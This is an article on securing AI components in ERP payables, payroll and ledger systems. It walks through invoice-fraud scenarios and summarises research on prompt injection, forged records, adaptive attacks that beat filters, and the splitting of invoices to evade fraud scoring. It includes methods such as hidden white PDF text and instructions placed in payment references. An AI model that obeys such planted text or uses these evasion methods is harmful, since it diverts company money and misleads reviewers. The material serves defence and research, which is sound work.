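# Securing AI components in ERP systems that handle payroll, supplier contracts and financial records

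## What ERP systems hold and where AI sits in them

Companies use enterprise resource planning (ERP) software to run their finance, purchasing and supply processes, and often HR and payroll too. SAP, Oracle, Workday and Microsoft all sell ERP systems. These systems are designed around a single set of records, so when a warehouse worker books in a delivery, the buyers, the accountants and the people who pay suppliers all see the same entry. As a result, one system holds the ledger, the contracts and negotiated prices, every employee's salary, and the bank account numbers to which most of the company's money goes.

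For decades ERP software followed fixed rules and left people to read documents and make judgments. *FinRobot* (Yang, Lin and colleagues, 2025) points out that rule-based workflows cope badly with unstructured documents and exceptions. Vendors have since added models that read invoices, score transactions, answer questions and carry out tasks. These models can go wrong by accident, like any software, or because someone deliberately manipulated what they read.

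### Paying suppliers, paying staff and keeping the ledger

A purchase starts when an employee asks for something and a manager approves the request. The ERP system issues a purchase order to the supplier, with the agreed quantity and price. When the goods arrive, someone records their receipt. The supplier sends an invoice, and a clerk (or, increasingly, a model) enters it. The system then runs the three-way match, which checks the invoice against the purchase order and the record of goods received. If all three agree within a set tolerance, and someone authorized to approve that amount does so, the invoice becomes a debt on the books. Days or weeks later, a payment run collects the invoices due and writes a file of transfers for the bank.

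The account numbers in that file usually come from the supplier master record, the ERP entry that holds a supplier's identity, terms and bank account. The payment run does not use the number printed on the invoice. A criminal who sends an invoice with a false account number therefore gains nothing until someone changes the number in the master record or sets up a new supplier. The three-way match does not catch that change, because purchase orders and goods receipts normally carry no bank account to compare.

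Monthly payroll uses the employee record. HR staff maintain salaries and tax details, managers approve hours and absences, and employees usually enter their own bank account on a self-service page. The payroll run calculates gross pay and subtracts tax and other deductions to get each person's net pay. A payroll administrator reviews the exceptions and releases the run, and a file goes to the bank. Payroll has no purchase order or receipt to check the payment against, so the closest thing to an independent check is an employee noticing on payday that the money has not arrived.

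Both processes end in the general ledger, the company's central account of what it owns, owes, earns and spends. Every posting has a debit side and a credit side of equal size. An invoice of €48,200 for materials, leaving out VAT, adds that amount both to materials and to what the company owes its suppliers. Payment clears the debt and lowers the bank balance by the same sum. At the end of the month, accountants close the books by estimating costs not yet invoiced, comparing accounts with bank statements, and correcting mistakes with adjustment journals. The software rejects any entry whose two sides differ, but it accepts a false entry that balances. For example, if the payment for those materials goes to a thief's account, the ledger still shows that the supplier was paid in full.

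What each person may do in an ERP system depends on their roles, which are bundles of permissions that an administrator assigns. Roles are designed around segregation of duties, the rule that no single person or program may carry out two steps that together allow fraud, such as creating a supplier and approving its payment. ERP vendors sell tools to enforce this rule. Oracle, for example, lists an Access Request Assistant that starts a segregation-of-duties analysis whenever a user asks for a new role.

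Separation of duties works because fraud then requires two people, and the second might object. AI can weaken this control even when user permissions stay the same. If the clerk who enters an invoice and the manager who approves it both rely on the same model's reading of the PDF, the manager's signature no longer adds an independent check.

### Five kinds of AI component

Vendors now use the word "agent" so broadly that product names are a poor guide to risk. It is more useful to ask what a component reads, what it can change, and who outside the company can influence its input.

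Document readers turn a page into fields. The current one in Oracle's ERP is Document IO, which uses large language models to interpret an invoice, label its contents and map the results to the fields of an invoice record. According to Oracle's *Payables Agent for Invoice Ingestion, Compliance, and Control*, it replaces an older engine that depended heavily on recognising the supplier correctly first. A document reader of this kind can change only the fields of an invoice that has yet to go through matching and approval, but its input comes entirely from outside, written by the supplier or somebody posing as the supplier. AI components that review inbound contracts also read text written by the other party. Workday's Contract Negotiation Agent, for example, analyses whole inbound contracts against the company's own playbook and proposes edits.

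Scoring and forecasting models work on rows of data. Oracle's predictive cash forecasting estimates short- and medium-term cash from live data, including customers' payment behaviour. SAP (2026) has a model for tables, SAP-RPT-1.5, and scheduled a feature for the third quarter of 2026 that retrieves rows from a customer's own data sets and gives them to the model as context for each prediction. Such a model produces a number for a rule or a person to act on, and usually changes no record itself. For example, an invoice with a low risk score may go straight through, while one with a high score waits for a reviewer. Outsiders have less room to influence the input here than with a PDF, but a supplier still chooses the amounts and dates on its invoices, a customer chooses when to pay, and the resulting rows may later be used as context or training data.

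Question-answering assistants search company records and reply in ordinary language. Workday released Sana to customers worldwide in March 2026 (Workday, 2026). Sana includes a self-service agent with more than 300 skills, and its enterprise version connects Workday to Gmail, Outlook, Salesforce and SharePoint. A single question to Workday's Payroll Agent can retrieve pay information about many workers. For example, a sample question in the administrator guide asks for every worker in a pay group who earned more than $4,000 gross in the last pay period (Workday, 2026).

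An assistant that only answers questions cannot alter records, though many assistants, including Sana, also carry out tasks. It can still read anything it has permission to read, which includes messages from strangers once a company connects its email. Where the permission check happens also matters. Workday's Financial Audit Agent has read-only access and gathers invoices, orders, receipts, contracts and payment evidence for auditors. It collects these documents without checking the security permissions of the person who asked, and Workday applies those permissions when that person opens the results. The agent therefore handles documents that its user may have no right to see, and confidentiality depends on Workday's check when the user opens the results.

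Strictly defined, an agent is a language model that chooses and carries out actions in software through tools. Microsoft's *Payables Agent overview* describes one in Business Central, Microsoft's ERP system for smaller companies. The agent monitors a mailbox, reads PDF invoices, finds the supplier and drafts the purchase invoice, using the same screens as a human user. The model chooses each step based on captions, tooltips and its general instructions, rather than following a programmed sequence. It can also read error messages and adjust its entries to get past them. This is convenient but slightly worrying, because some error messages come from controls meant to block an entry.

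Other vendors' agents have more access to financial records. Oracle made four finance agents generally available in its release 26B. Its Ledger Agent can create adjustment journals, and its Payments Agent evaluates when to pay suppliers, helps execute the payments and can interact with bank systems. SAP planned to release an Invoicing Assistant and a Payroll Assistant in June 2026, the latter coordinating several agents to prepare payroll runs. *Workday Launches AI Agent Deluge, Acquires Agentic Identity Startup* (Whiting, 2026) reports that Workday presented "autopilot" agents for HR, payroll and finance at its conference in October.

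Yang and colleagues built an agent system that fills in account numbers, amounts and dates from submitted documents and starts the transfer. On wire transfers and staff reimbursements at a mid-sized financial institution, they measured up to 40% less processing time and a 94% drop in the error rate. But an error rate on routine work is a poor guide to how the system handles a document written to mislead it.

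What an agent can change depends on whose permissions it uses. In Workday's delegate mode, the agent acts for a person, and the system checks that person's permissions. In ambient mode, the agent acts under its own identity and permissions, usually on a schedule or a trigger. Segregation of duties ought to apply to an ambient agent as it would to a clerk.

Agents also reach systems outside the ERP system through software called connectors. These often use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for attaching tools to language models. SAP's Joule Studio, for instance, lets customers build agents that use outside tools through MCP. Each added connector lets more people put text in front of the agent.

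All of these depend on platforms that train and host them. SAP's generative AI hub gives developers access to models and is due to supply those models with company data, while its AI Agent Hub keeps an inventory of agents, language models and MCP servers. SAP already hosts Mistral's models and has announced plans to make Anthropic's Claude a primary reasoning component across its products. Workday's Agent System of Record creates an account for each agent and stores its agents' private keys. Workday advises customers to leave machine-learning data contributions switched on if they want its agents to work fully.

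A platform has access to prompts, company data and credentials, and a change to it alters the behaviour of every component that runs on it. The outsiders who can influence a platform are the ERP vendor, model makers and connector developers. Suppliers' invoices do not normally configure it. In a cloud service, other customers matter too, because each company has only a tenant, its own separated part of a shared system.

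### Harms, attackers and methods

A manipulated component can cause three kinds of damage: disclosure, false records and misdirected money. Disclosure means that salaries, contract prices or unpublished results reach someone with no right to them, and it cannot be undone. False records are entries that do not match the facts, such as a changed bank account or an adjustment journal without a reason. Accountants can reverse them once they find them. Misdirected money has left the company, and recovering it depends on how fast the banks act. A false record often comes shortly before the money is misdirected, and stopping a fraud between the two costs least. Sometimes the false record is itself the goal, as when a manager wants to hide a loss.

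The attackers differ mainly in what they can touch:

- A supplier has a legitimate channel into the system and writes the invoices, contracts and catalogue entries that the models read. It may want to be paid twice, or to learn what its competitors charge.
- An outsider has no business relationship, but an invoice mailbox that is open to suppliers is open to everyone. The more dangerous outsider has broken into a supplier's email and writes from the real address.
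- An employee already holds a role, knows the approval limits and can question the assistant all day. Some employees also label the past transactions from which a fraud model learns.
- A software provider supplies the ERP system, a model or a connector. It need not be dishonest, since anyone who breaks into the provider gains the same reach.

The main technique for attacking a language model is prompt injection, which uses text to make the model follow an attacker's instructions instead of its operator's. It works because the model receives instructions and data as one stream of text, with no firm boundary between them. An employee can type such text straight into a chat window. In indirect prompt injection, the attacker needs no login and instead plants the text in data that the model reads, such as an invoice, an email or a supplier's profile, and the model then treats that text as an instruction.

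Scoring models are vulnerable to evasion, in which an attacker changes an input so that a trained model misjudges it, without altering the model itself. A fraudster might, for example, split one large invoice into several unremarkable ones. Poisoning happens earlier, when an attacker corrupts the examples or documents from which a model learns or draws its answers. The attacker might mark fraudulent invoices as correct for months, or add a false payment policy to the folder that an assistant searches.

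An attacker may need none of these. A false claim in a well-made document can be enough, as can an ordinary, non-AI flaw in the ERP code.

It is hard to establish how often any of this happens inside ERP systems. Onapsis (2026), which sells security products for SAP systems and so has an interest in the answer, surveyed 204 senior cybersecurity leaders at US organisations with more than 1,000 employees in June 2026. Of these, 58% said their organisations had started within the previous six months to use AI applications or agents that touch the ERP system. The survey also found that 86% had integrated AI directly into their ERP code or would soon do so, a figure that combines completed work with plans.

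Onapsis' *The State of AI and ERP Security* (2026) reports that 21.6% of respondents, or about 44, confirmed an incident in the past twelve months in which attackers used AI to exploit critical business platforms. Another 15.2% suspected one.

The 22% figure covers attackers who used AI as a tool. It does not measure attacks on the ERP system's own AI components. Such an attacker may have used a language model to find an unpatched server, and the victim may have had no AI in its ERP system at all. The figure is also less certain because a victim can rarely see what software the intruder used, and 68.6% of the same respondents were only somewhat or not very confident that their defences could detect an AI-based attack. "Critical business platforms" is also a broader category than ERP, since 31.2% of the respondents' organisations run Salesforce, which is best known for software that manages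 customer relationships. Onapsis also gives two values for lack of confidence in AI's security as a reason for internal resistance to AI, 75% in the press release and 65% in the later write-up. The adoption figures are probably more useful. They suggest that many large companies connected AI to their ERP systems only in the first half of 2026 and have had little time to learn how it fails.

### An invoice for €48,200

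Suppose an outsider breaks into a supplier's mailbox, takes a real invoice for €48,200 and changes the bank account number. The invoice then goes to a company that has paid this supplier for years. The order is genuine, the goods have arrived and the price is right, so the account number is the only detail that is wrong.

In a company that uses Microsoft's Payables Agent, the email arrives in the mailbox that the agent monitors. Microsoft recommends keeping this address internal so that employees check invoices for fraud before forwarding them, but customers can choose not to. If suppliers write to the address directly, the software may process the email before any person sees it. The document reader then extracts the supplier's name, the amount and the other details exactly as they appear on the page.

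Next the agent looks up the supplier. Because the supplier has a long history with the company, the agent finds an existing record, which helps the attacker. For an unknown supplier, a supervisor can tell the agent to create a record from the invoice details, and that record starts out blocked for all processing. Microsoft notes that companies usually approve new suppliers and their bank accounts by calling the supplier's finance department. With an existing supplier, the block does not apply and nobody has a reason to call. The agent then drafts the purchase invoice. Microsoft lists purchase order matching, approval flows and anomaly detection as unsupported by the agent, so the company has to do them elsewhere.

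Oracle's Payables Agent matches invoices to orders and receipts and applies fraud checks. If an invoice has a changed bank account number but the goods and price are real, the match correctly succeeds. A scoring model then receives a familiar supplier, a normal amount and a normal date. Whether it flags the invoice depends on whether its inputs include the bank account number, and whether that number comes from the invoice or is the old one from the master record.

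A careful clerk might now ask an assistant whether the supplier has changed banks. If the assistant can search company email, it may well find a message that an attacker sent the week before, from the supplier's real address, announcing the new account. The clerk then gets an answer that cites the attacker's email as its source.

Up to this point the money would still go to the old account, because the master record has not changed. The fraud therefore depends on who or what has permission to edit the supplier's bank details. A clerk with that permission would need convincing, but by now has an invoice, an email and an assistant's answer that all agree. An AI agent with that permission may need less convincing, since a request to update bank details looks routine. A fixed rule would stop the payment in either case if it held every changed account until someone phoned the supplier on a number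 already on file.

Without such a rule, the payment run sends €48,200 to the new account and clears the debt in the ledger. A closing agent then compares the ledger with the bank statement and finds nothing to report, because both show €48,200 going out. The company learns of the theft weeks later, when the real supplier sends a reminder.

The other attackers could use the same invoice differently. An employee in accounts payable could enter the new account and cite the email as the reason. A compromised connector could alter the number on its way from the agent to the ERP system. The invoice itself would then be correct, so reading it carefully would not reveal the change. The outsider, who has so far changed only a visible number, could also add text to the PDF that no person is likely to notice but that a language model will read along with everything else.

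## Invoices and records that carry hidden instructions

The outsider can easily add a sentence to the €48,200 invoice, but whether the sentence has any effect depends on how the invoice gets from the mailbox to the model.

A PDF file is essentially a list of drawing commands, each of which places certain characters at certain coordinates in a given font, size and colour. A person sees the finished drawing, but a program that extracts the text usually skips the drawing and collects only the characters, which together form the file's text layer. Colour and size are normally lost, so a white sentence on a white background, invisible to a reader, becomes the same plain text as the total due.

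The software then pastes this text into the model's context window, which is all the text the model processes at one time. The window already holds the operator's instructions, the user's request, descriptions of the available tools and the results of earlier steps. The model uses all of this to produce its next output, which may be an answer or a tool call, such as a request to draft an invoice or edit a supplier's record. Ordinary code carries out the call with whatever permissions the agent has.

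When a language model reads an invoice, nothing checks which sentences came from the operator and which came from the invoice. Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents*, trace indirect prompt injection to this lack of an enforced boundary between instructions and data. Databases once had a similar weakness, called SQL injection, in which an attacker typed part of a database command into a web form and the database ran it. Programmers could fix that because a database follows an exact grammar, which lets them send the command and the data separately. Language models have no such grammar. Model makers label the operator's text and the outside text differently and train the model to give the operator priority, but training only makes the model less likely to obey the outside text.

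The damage depends on what the component can do. A document reader without tools can only fill in fields incorrectly. An agent that can edit the supplier master record could change the bank account number, which is all the outsider still needs to divert payments.

### Text that only the software reads

Positive Security's *Banking AI XSS* (2026) describes an attack on the live AI assistant of the security firm's business bank. The testers made an invoice PDF with instructions hidden in white text. When a user uploaded it and asked the assistant to add the beneficiary from the file, the hidden instructions made it repeat a "beneficiary name" that was actually web code. The bank's web page ran the code, which gave the testers control of the user's banking session.

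The bank fixed the problem two days after the report, apparently by encoding the assistant's replies so that browsers no longer run them as code. The second half of the attack relied on an old type of web flaw, and repairing it was enough to stop the takeover, though the assistant can presumably still read white text. The bank also seemed to have filters against prompt injection, but the testers found that a polite request triggered them less easily than a blunt order addressed to the AI.

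White text is one way to make the text that software reads differ from the page a person sees. A PDF can also hold text behind an image, outside the visible page area or in a type size too small to notice. A scanned invoice often has an invisible text layer from character-recognition software, and whoever makes the file can change that text. Hybrid electronic invoice formats, such as Germany's ZUGFeRD, attach a structured data file to the PDF. The accounting software reads the data file while the clerk reads the page, and the format doesn't ensure that the two match.

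Companies can check an invoice for hidden text by using software to convert the page to an image, run character recognition on it and compare the result with the file's text layer. A large mismatch is a good reason to hold the invoice. However, this check finds only hidden text, so an attacker can avoid it by putting the instructions in a visible notice that looks like a normal part of the bill.

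### Fields that outsiders can fill

Invoices are the obvious carrier, but ERP systems store text from strangers in many other places.

| Field | Who can write it | What may read it later |
|---|---|---|
| Invoice notes and line descriptions | Suppliers, and anyone who knows the invoice mailbox | Document reader, payables agent |
| Payment reference on a bank statement | Anyone who sends the company money | Payment-matching model, finance assistant |
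| Supplier portal forms and catalogue entries | Current and would-be suppliers | Purchasing agent, question-answering assistant |
| Contract drafts and annexes | The other party | Contract review agent |
| CVs and cover letters | Any job applicant | Recruiting assistant |

Some of these fields keep their contents for years. A supplier may fill in a portal form in March, and an assistant may not retrieve the text until October, when an accountant asks about something else. By then it will be hard to trace a strange answer to the supplier who caused it.

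Payment references probably deserve more attention than they get. Anyone who has the company's account number, which the company prints on its invoices, can send a payment with a reference, even without a business relationship with the company or an open mailbox to write to.

*How we helped Bunq secure their financial AI assistant* (Vissers and Van hamme, 2026) describes a controlled attack on the AI assistant of bunq, a digital bank with more than 20 million customers. Vissers and Van hamme, who work for a firm that sells monitoring for AI agents, transferred only €0.02 to an account and put instructions in the description field. When the account holder asked about recent transactions, the assistant retrieved the transfer with the others, followed the instructions and displayed a false request to log in again. Such a message is far more believable than a phishing email because it appears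 inside the bank's own app and can mention real transactions. The bank's existing filters missed the instructions because they blended in with ordinary transaction data. The bank has since fixed the flaw, and the testers checked the fix.

The test targeted a bank's customer assistant rather than an ERP system, and no money was stolen, but hidden instructions could reach an ERP system by the same route. Companies regularly import bank statements, which include payment references, into their ERP systems to match incoming payments with open invoices. Blue41, the testers' firm, advises keeping transaction descriptions out of the model's context unless the task needs them. Matching incoming payments often does need them, because the company uses the reference to identify which invoice the customer has paid.

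Length limits offer only partial protection. SEPA, the European transfer system, allows 140 characters in a reference and forbids the angle brackets that web code needs. Positive Security split its text across two one-cent transfers, described the forbidden characters in words and relied on the model to reassemble the pieces. This demonstration is weaker than the one with the PDF because the testers repeated some of the instructions in the user's own prompt to avoid sending many suspicious transfers through a live bank.

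### Planted instructions, forged records and false claims

A planted instruction makes the model do something that nobody at the company asked for, such as changing a supplier's bank account while entering an invoice. A false claim contains no instruction. The model reads the document correctly, but the document is wrong, as with the €48,200 invoice with the wrong account number or a CV that lists jobs the applicant never held. Choi and colleagues mention separate research in which invented experience, hidden in CVs, biased the models that screened them.

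Choi and colleagues studied record forgery, which they call agent data injection. Suppose a tool gives the agent an email as a record with a sender and a body. The mail system fills in the sender, so the agent has some reason to rely on it. But a stranger writes the body, and can include text that looks like the end of that record and the start of another with the finance director as its sender, so the model may read the one email as two.

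The difference from a planted instruction fits in two lines. Let *I* stand for the instructions, *T* for data that the agent can trust, *U* for untrusted data and *A* for the attacker's text, which always arrives inside *U*. If a planted instruction succeeds, the model *M* behaves almost as if *A* had been among its instructions:

*M*(*I*, *T*, *U* + *A*) ≈ *M*(*I* + *A*, *T*, *U*)

If a forgery succeeds, the model behaves almost as if *A* had been among the trusted data:

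*M*(*I*, *T*, *U* + *A*) ≈ *M*(*I*, *T* + *A*, *U*)

After a forgery, the agent still does the user's task but using facts supplied by the attacker, so a check on whether it has strayed from that task will tend to find nothing. A false claim stays in *U* and does harm only if the company acts on *U* without checking.

A forged record with the wrong punctuation can still mislead a language model, although an ordinary program would reject it. Choi and colleagues tried forged entries in JSON, a common format for passing records between programs, on six models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. The forgeries misled the models in 31% to 43% of attempts. With OpenAI's GPT-5.2, the rate stayed between 36% and 43% even when the forgery used curly quotation marks or dollar signs in place of the correct characters. Completeness mattered more than punctuation, as fragments of a record worked in only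 12% to 20% of attempts across the six models.

The team then tested a GPT-5.2 agent in AgentDojo, a simulated office and bank that researchers use for such attacks. Of 935 attacks with planted instructions, 0.2% succeeded. Of 108 attacks with forged records, 49.1% did. Adding defences gave these results:

| Defence | How it works | Forged-record attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| None beyond the model's own training | | 49.1% |
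| Llama Prompt Guard 2 | A classifier looks for injected instructions in incoming text | 50.0% |
| AlignmentCheck | A second model checks whether actions fit the user's request | 45.4% |
| IsolateGPT | The agent makes a plan before it reads outside data | 40.7% |
| Random field names | Software adds an unpredictable code to every field name | 28.7% |
| CaMeL without its rules | The model that reads outside data cannot call tools | 25.0% |
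| Progent | Rules limit the agent's tool calls and their contents | 22.2% |
| CaMeL in strict mode | Provenance labels follow each value, and rules check them before an action | 0% |

Prompt Guard detected none of the 108 forgeries. This is not very surprising, since the forgeries contain nothing that looks like an order. But Prompt Guard also detected only about a third of the planted instructions. AlignmentCheck passed 94 of the forgeries and referred 14 to a human. In 13 of those 14 cases it gave an unrelated reason, so the reviewer would have looked in the wrong place.

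Random field names work because an attacker cannot guess them and so cannot forge a convincing field. Most of the attacks that still succeeded added a false item to a list that the agent processed as a whole, such as an extra transaction in a history it was adding up. This weakness is a problem for accounting, where users often ask for totals.

CaMeL's strict mode stopped every attack, but the agent completed only 36.5% of its ordinary tasks, compared with 86.5% without the defence. It completed 83.3% with random field names and 81.4% with Progent. Most companies would not accept a payables agent that fails at nearly two thirds of its work, though rules written for a narrow job such as invoice entry might reduce task completion less than rules for a general office assistant would.

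None of these tests used an ERP system. The closest parallel is Choi and colleagues' attack on coding agents, including Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. They forged an entire earlier step, so the agent merged a code change that it treated as already reviewed. The agents asked the user for approval before merging, but they explained the request with the same false history. In purchasing, the equivalent would be a supplier's note that passes for the result of a completed bank-account check.

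### A filter that stopped only the familiar attack

Debenedetti and colleagues released the AgentDojo benchmark in 2024. It gives an agent working tools and an ordinary task, and places the attacker's text in something the agent has to read. The tools change the state of simulated accounts, so the benchmark can check whether a transfer went out. The banking part has 16 user tasks, such as paying a bill from a file, and nine attacker goals, such as sending money to the attacker. Pairing each task with each goal gives 144 cases. The usual attack is a fixed block of text that poses as an important message from the user to the AI.

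That fixed text is now a poor test of security. In *AutoDojo*, Ma, Li and colleagues (2026) retested it on the banking cases. It succeeded in 63.9% of them against GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, in 6.9% against the newer GPT-5.4-mini and in none against Claude Haiku 4.5. The newer models may be harder to mislead in general, or they may mainly have learned to recognise a well-known message.

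AutoDojo tests this by letting the attack adapt. A language model reviews earlier attempts and their success rates, suggests why some failed and writes a new version. It gets six rounds for each target and never sees the agent's reasoning or learns which defence is in place. A real attacker could get much the same feedback by counting the payments that arrive.

One of the defences in the test was PIGuard, a filter that scores each sentence and removes those that look like injected instructions. It stopped the fixed attack in every banking case on all five models in the main comparison. The adaptive attack gave a different picture:

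| Model | Adaptive attack, no filter | Adaptive attack, PIGuard |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 67.4% | 56.3% |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 23.6% | 1.4% |
| DeepSeek-v4-Flash | 13.2% | 9.0% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 10.4% | 6.3% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 2.1% | 0.7% |

On GPT-4o-mini, the filter prevented only about a sixth of the adaptive attacks that would otherwise have worked. It helped a good deal more on Gemini-2.5-Flash. The differences for the last three models are two to six cases out of 144, and Ma and colleagues did not repeat the runs, so the results support only the rough conclusion that a filter lowers the attack success rate by an amount that is hard to predict. The filter's perfect score against the fixed attack does not predict how much it will help against adaptive ones.

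One of their examples involves a household bill. The fixed attack inserted a command to the AI in the middle of the bill, and PIGuard deleted nearly all of the inserted text. The adaptive version looked like the rest of a bill, with a tiny fee, payment details and notice of a new account. No sentence read as a command, so the filter passed the bill unchanged. The agent paid the attacker and reported the bill as settled. Whether this still counts as a planted instruction is debatable, because it is very close to a false claim, which contains no command for the filter to detect.

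AgentDojo's assistant takes the account number from the bill, whereas an ERP payment run takes it from the supplier master record, which is safer. A company loses this protection if it lets an agent update supplier records from the invoices it reads.

The wording of the task also affects the risk. Ma and colleagues sorted AgentDojo's tasks by how much the user leaves to outside text. With GPT-4o-mini and PIGuard, adaptive attacks succeeded in 17.3% of cases when the user specified everything, 31.1% when the agent had to look up details such as the amount or the payee, and 54.2% when the agent's choice of actions depended on the outside text. The last figure rests on only 24 cases, but the order is plausible. Invoice entry belongs mostly in the middle group, since the company specifies the task and the details come from the document. A general instruction to deal with whatever is in the mailbox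 belongs in the last and most dangerous group.

PIGuard did not reduce task completion on the banking tasks. On the travel tasks, however, GPT-4o-mini's completion rate without any attack fell from 65% to 25%, because the filter also removed harmless text that the agent needed. The filter might also remove needed text from contracts, because they consist largely of sentences that tell somebody what to do.

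### Turning text into a picture

In September 2026, Zhang, Baroian and colleagues proposed a different defence in *Render Before Reading*. Before the model reads any outside text, ordinary software turns that text into a picture of black letters on white. The operator's instructions stay as text. The software deletes nothing, and the model can still read the contents.

Models are more likely to follow instructions in text than in pictures because they learn to follow instructions almost entirely from text, while pictures mostly appear in training as things to describe. When Zhang and colleagues gave six models one instruction as text and a conflicting one as a picture, the models followed the text 2 to 300 times as often as the picture.

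The team then tried to break the defence by having two automated attackers and seven human experts look for texts that would make an agent misbehave on AgentDojo's banking tasks. The experts spent 144 hours on this. The team pooled the texts that worked, replayed them against six models, and counted a combination of user task and attacker goal as broken if any text in the pool succeeded.

| Model | Outside text as text | Outside text as a picture |
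|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 14.3% | 11.9% |
| GPT-5.5 | 19.0% | 16.7% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 97.6% | 9.5% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 83.3% | 31.0% |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 77.8% | 40.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 100.0% | 97.8% |

With only about 45 combinations per model, the improvements for Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 each amount to roughly one combination. Rendering made a large difference for three of the weaker models and hardly any for Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite.

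Claude Haiku 4.5's results here are very different from those in AutoDojo, where the adaptive attack succeeded in 2.1% of banking cases. One reason is that the pool gives the attacker hundreds of attempts at each combination. The other is a special system prompt that told Haiku it had enough information to act and should not ask for clarification. Under the default prompt, Haiku often held back when a financial request was vague, and no attack succeeded in the reported trials. Companies that want to process invoices without interruptions may be tempted to write a similar prompt, but results for a more hesitant agent may then no longer apply.

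Rendering adds expense and reduces accuracy somewhat. In two tests of longer tasks, in customer service and programming, it raised the cost of using the models by 26% to 55%. Task completion fell by about one to two percentage points in customer service. In programming, where a single wrong character can spoil an edit, two of the three models lost nine or ten points.

A single wrong character can also make an invoice wrong. Zhang and colleagues measured how accurately ten models copied items that contain a digit, an @ sign or a web address. All ten scored 100% on text. On pictures, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro again scored 100%, GPT-5.4 mini scored 97.3% and Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 92.7%. At that rate, Haiku would make about two mistakes on an invoice with 30 such items. Many of the errors were in long runs of digits, where the models miscounted zeros or swapped numbers. International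 bank account numbers contain check digits that catch most such errors, but invoice numbers usually have none. A company could use ordinary code to copy the numbers from the text layer and use the model only to interpret the page, though the researchers did not test this.

These mistakes also make the defence look slightly better than it is. In the main results, an attack counts as successful only if the agent got every detail right, so a transfer counted as a failure if the agent misread the attacker's account details. With the fixed attacks, the success rate against GPT-5.4 mini on pictures was 7.7%, or 12.3% including attempts with wrong details.

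Many invoices arrive as scans or photographs. Rendering offers no protection against instructions in these files because the instructions are already in a picture. For a normal PDF, the method draws the text that the software has extracted, so hidden white text would reappear in black for the model to read. Drawing the original page instead would leave out whatever a person cannot see, but Zhang and colleagues did not measure that.

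Further training may also weaken this protection. After the team trained three open models on harmless instructions presented as images, the success rate of image-based attacks rose by 13 to 19 percentage points. Developers who train models to operate software from screenshots could unintentionally make them more vulnerable in the same way.

### What this means for an invoice mailbox

Filters are worth running on incoming invoices because they cost little to run and catch careless attacks. They should not count as a payment control, because an attacker who can email invoices can try several wordings of a hidden instruction, and the wordings most likely to get past a filter look like normal business text.

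Model training has probably done more to stop these attacks. In Zhang and colleagues' test, the pooled attacks succeeded against the better-trained models in roughly one combination in six, and against several cheaper models in most combinations. A single malicious invoice would succeed less often, because these figures assume the attacker can use every attack in the pool. But a large company may receive thousands of invoices a month, and the attacker needs only one payment of €48,200. The choice of model therefore affects security, and a company should retest the system before moving invoice reading to a cheaper model.

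Rendering suits companies that have to use one of the weaker models, receive most invoices as text and have another way to verify the numbers. It would add little for a company that already uses a strong model or receives mostly scans.

None of the three does much against the first version of the invoice, in which the outsider changed only the account number. A model that ignores every planted instruction will still enter that number as printed. Catching the change requires comparing the number with something the sender did not write, such as the account already in the supplier master record.

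## Transactions shaped to pass fraud and anomaly detection

A fraud-scoring model can use many inputs, including whether the account number on an invoice matches the one in the supplier master record. Most scoring models process numbers and don't follow instructions, so hidden text doesn't affect them. To avoid detection, an attacker has to make the transaction itself look ordinary.

### From a record to a score

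Before a model can score a payment or journal entry, software turns the record into a row of numbers called features. Some features come straight from the record. *AuditCopilot* (2025) lists the date, currency, user, tax rate, amount and free-text description among the fields of a journal entry. The amount is already a number, but the software has to convert the currency, usually by creating one column per currency and writing 1 in the column that applies and 0 in the rest (one-hot encoding). Other features summarise several records, such as the total a supplier has invoiced over the past 30 days.

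A supervised fraud model learns from past transactions that people have labelled as fraudulent or honest, and its score is roughly a probability of fraud. An anomaly detector learns the regular patterns in unlabelled data and gives high scores to records that fit them badly. The company then reviews everything above a threshold, or starts with the highest scores and continues until the reviewers run out of time. *AuditCopilot* instead uses general-purpose language models to look for anomalies, and these may also follow instructions planted in the description field.

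A small invented model shows the arithmetic:

*z* = −4 + 0.9·ln(amount/1,000) + 1.5·(bank account changed recently) + 1.2·(round amount)

Each of the last two brackets is 1 if the statement inside it is true and 0 if it is false. A round amount is a multiple of €1,000. The model converts *z* into a score between 0 and 1 with the formula *p* = 1/(1 + e^(−*z*)) and flags an invoice if the score is at least 0.5, which means *z* is at least 0. Because of the logarithm, doubling any amount adds 0.62 to *z*.

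The score for the outsider's €48,200 invoice depends on how the software sets the bank-account feature. If it compares the account number on the invoice with the one on file, the feature is 1, the score is 0.73 and somebody reviews the invoice. If it checks only whether the master record has changed, which it has not yet, the score is 0.37 and the invoice passes.

### One invoice becomes four

Evasion can be stated as a search problem. Let *f*(*x*) be the score of a record *x*, and *τ* the threshold. Let *V* be the set of records that the ERP system would accept as valid, and *C* the fields that the attacker controls. The attacker starts from a fraudulent record with *f*(*x*) ≥ *τ* and looks for a record *x′* that meets these conditions:

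- *f*(*x′*) < *τ*, so the model lets it through.
- *x′* belongs to *V*, so no ordinary validation check rejects it.
- *x′* equals *x* in every field outside *C*.
- *x′* is near *x*, meaning that the cost of the change stays within the attacker's budget.

*Insights on Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Machine Learning* (Dyrmishi, Djilani et al., 2025) uses the term mutability for the limit on which fields can change, and treats it as one part of feasibility, along with permitted values and dependencies between fields. In image recognition, an altered input is usually "near" the original if a person cannot see the difference, but a thief altering an invoice cares more about money. Cutting a €40,000 invoice to €400 would fool the invented model, but it would give up 99% of the proceeds.

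Splitting the invoice costs much less. Suppose that the supplier's bank account has recently changed in the master record:

| What the model scores | *z* | Score | Flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| One invoice of €40,000 | 2.02 | 0.88 | Yes |
| One invoice of €39,480 | 0.81 | 0.69 | Yes |
| Each of four invoices of €9,870 | −0.44 | 0.39 | No |
| The 30-day total of those four invoices | 0.81 | 0.69 | Yes |

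Avoiding a round number helps the attacker but is not enough to pass detection without also splitting the invoice. The four invoices together bring in only €520 less than the original. Three invoices of €13,160 would also pass, scoring 0.45 each, but using four keeps each one below a €10,000 approval limit, if the company has one.

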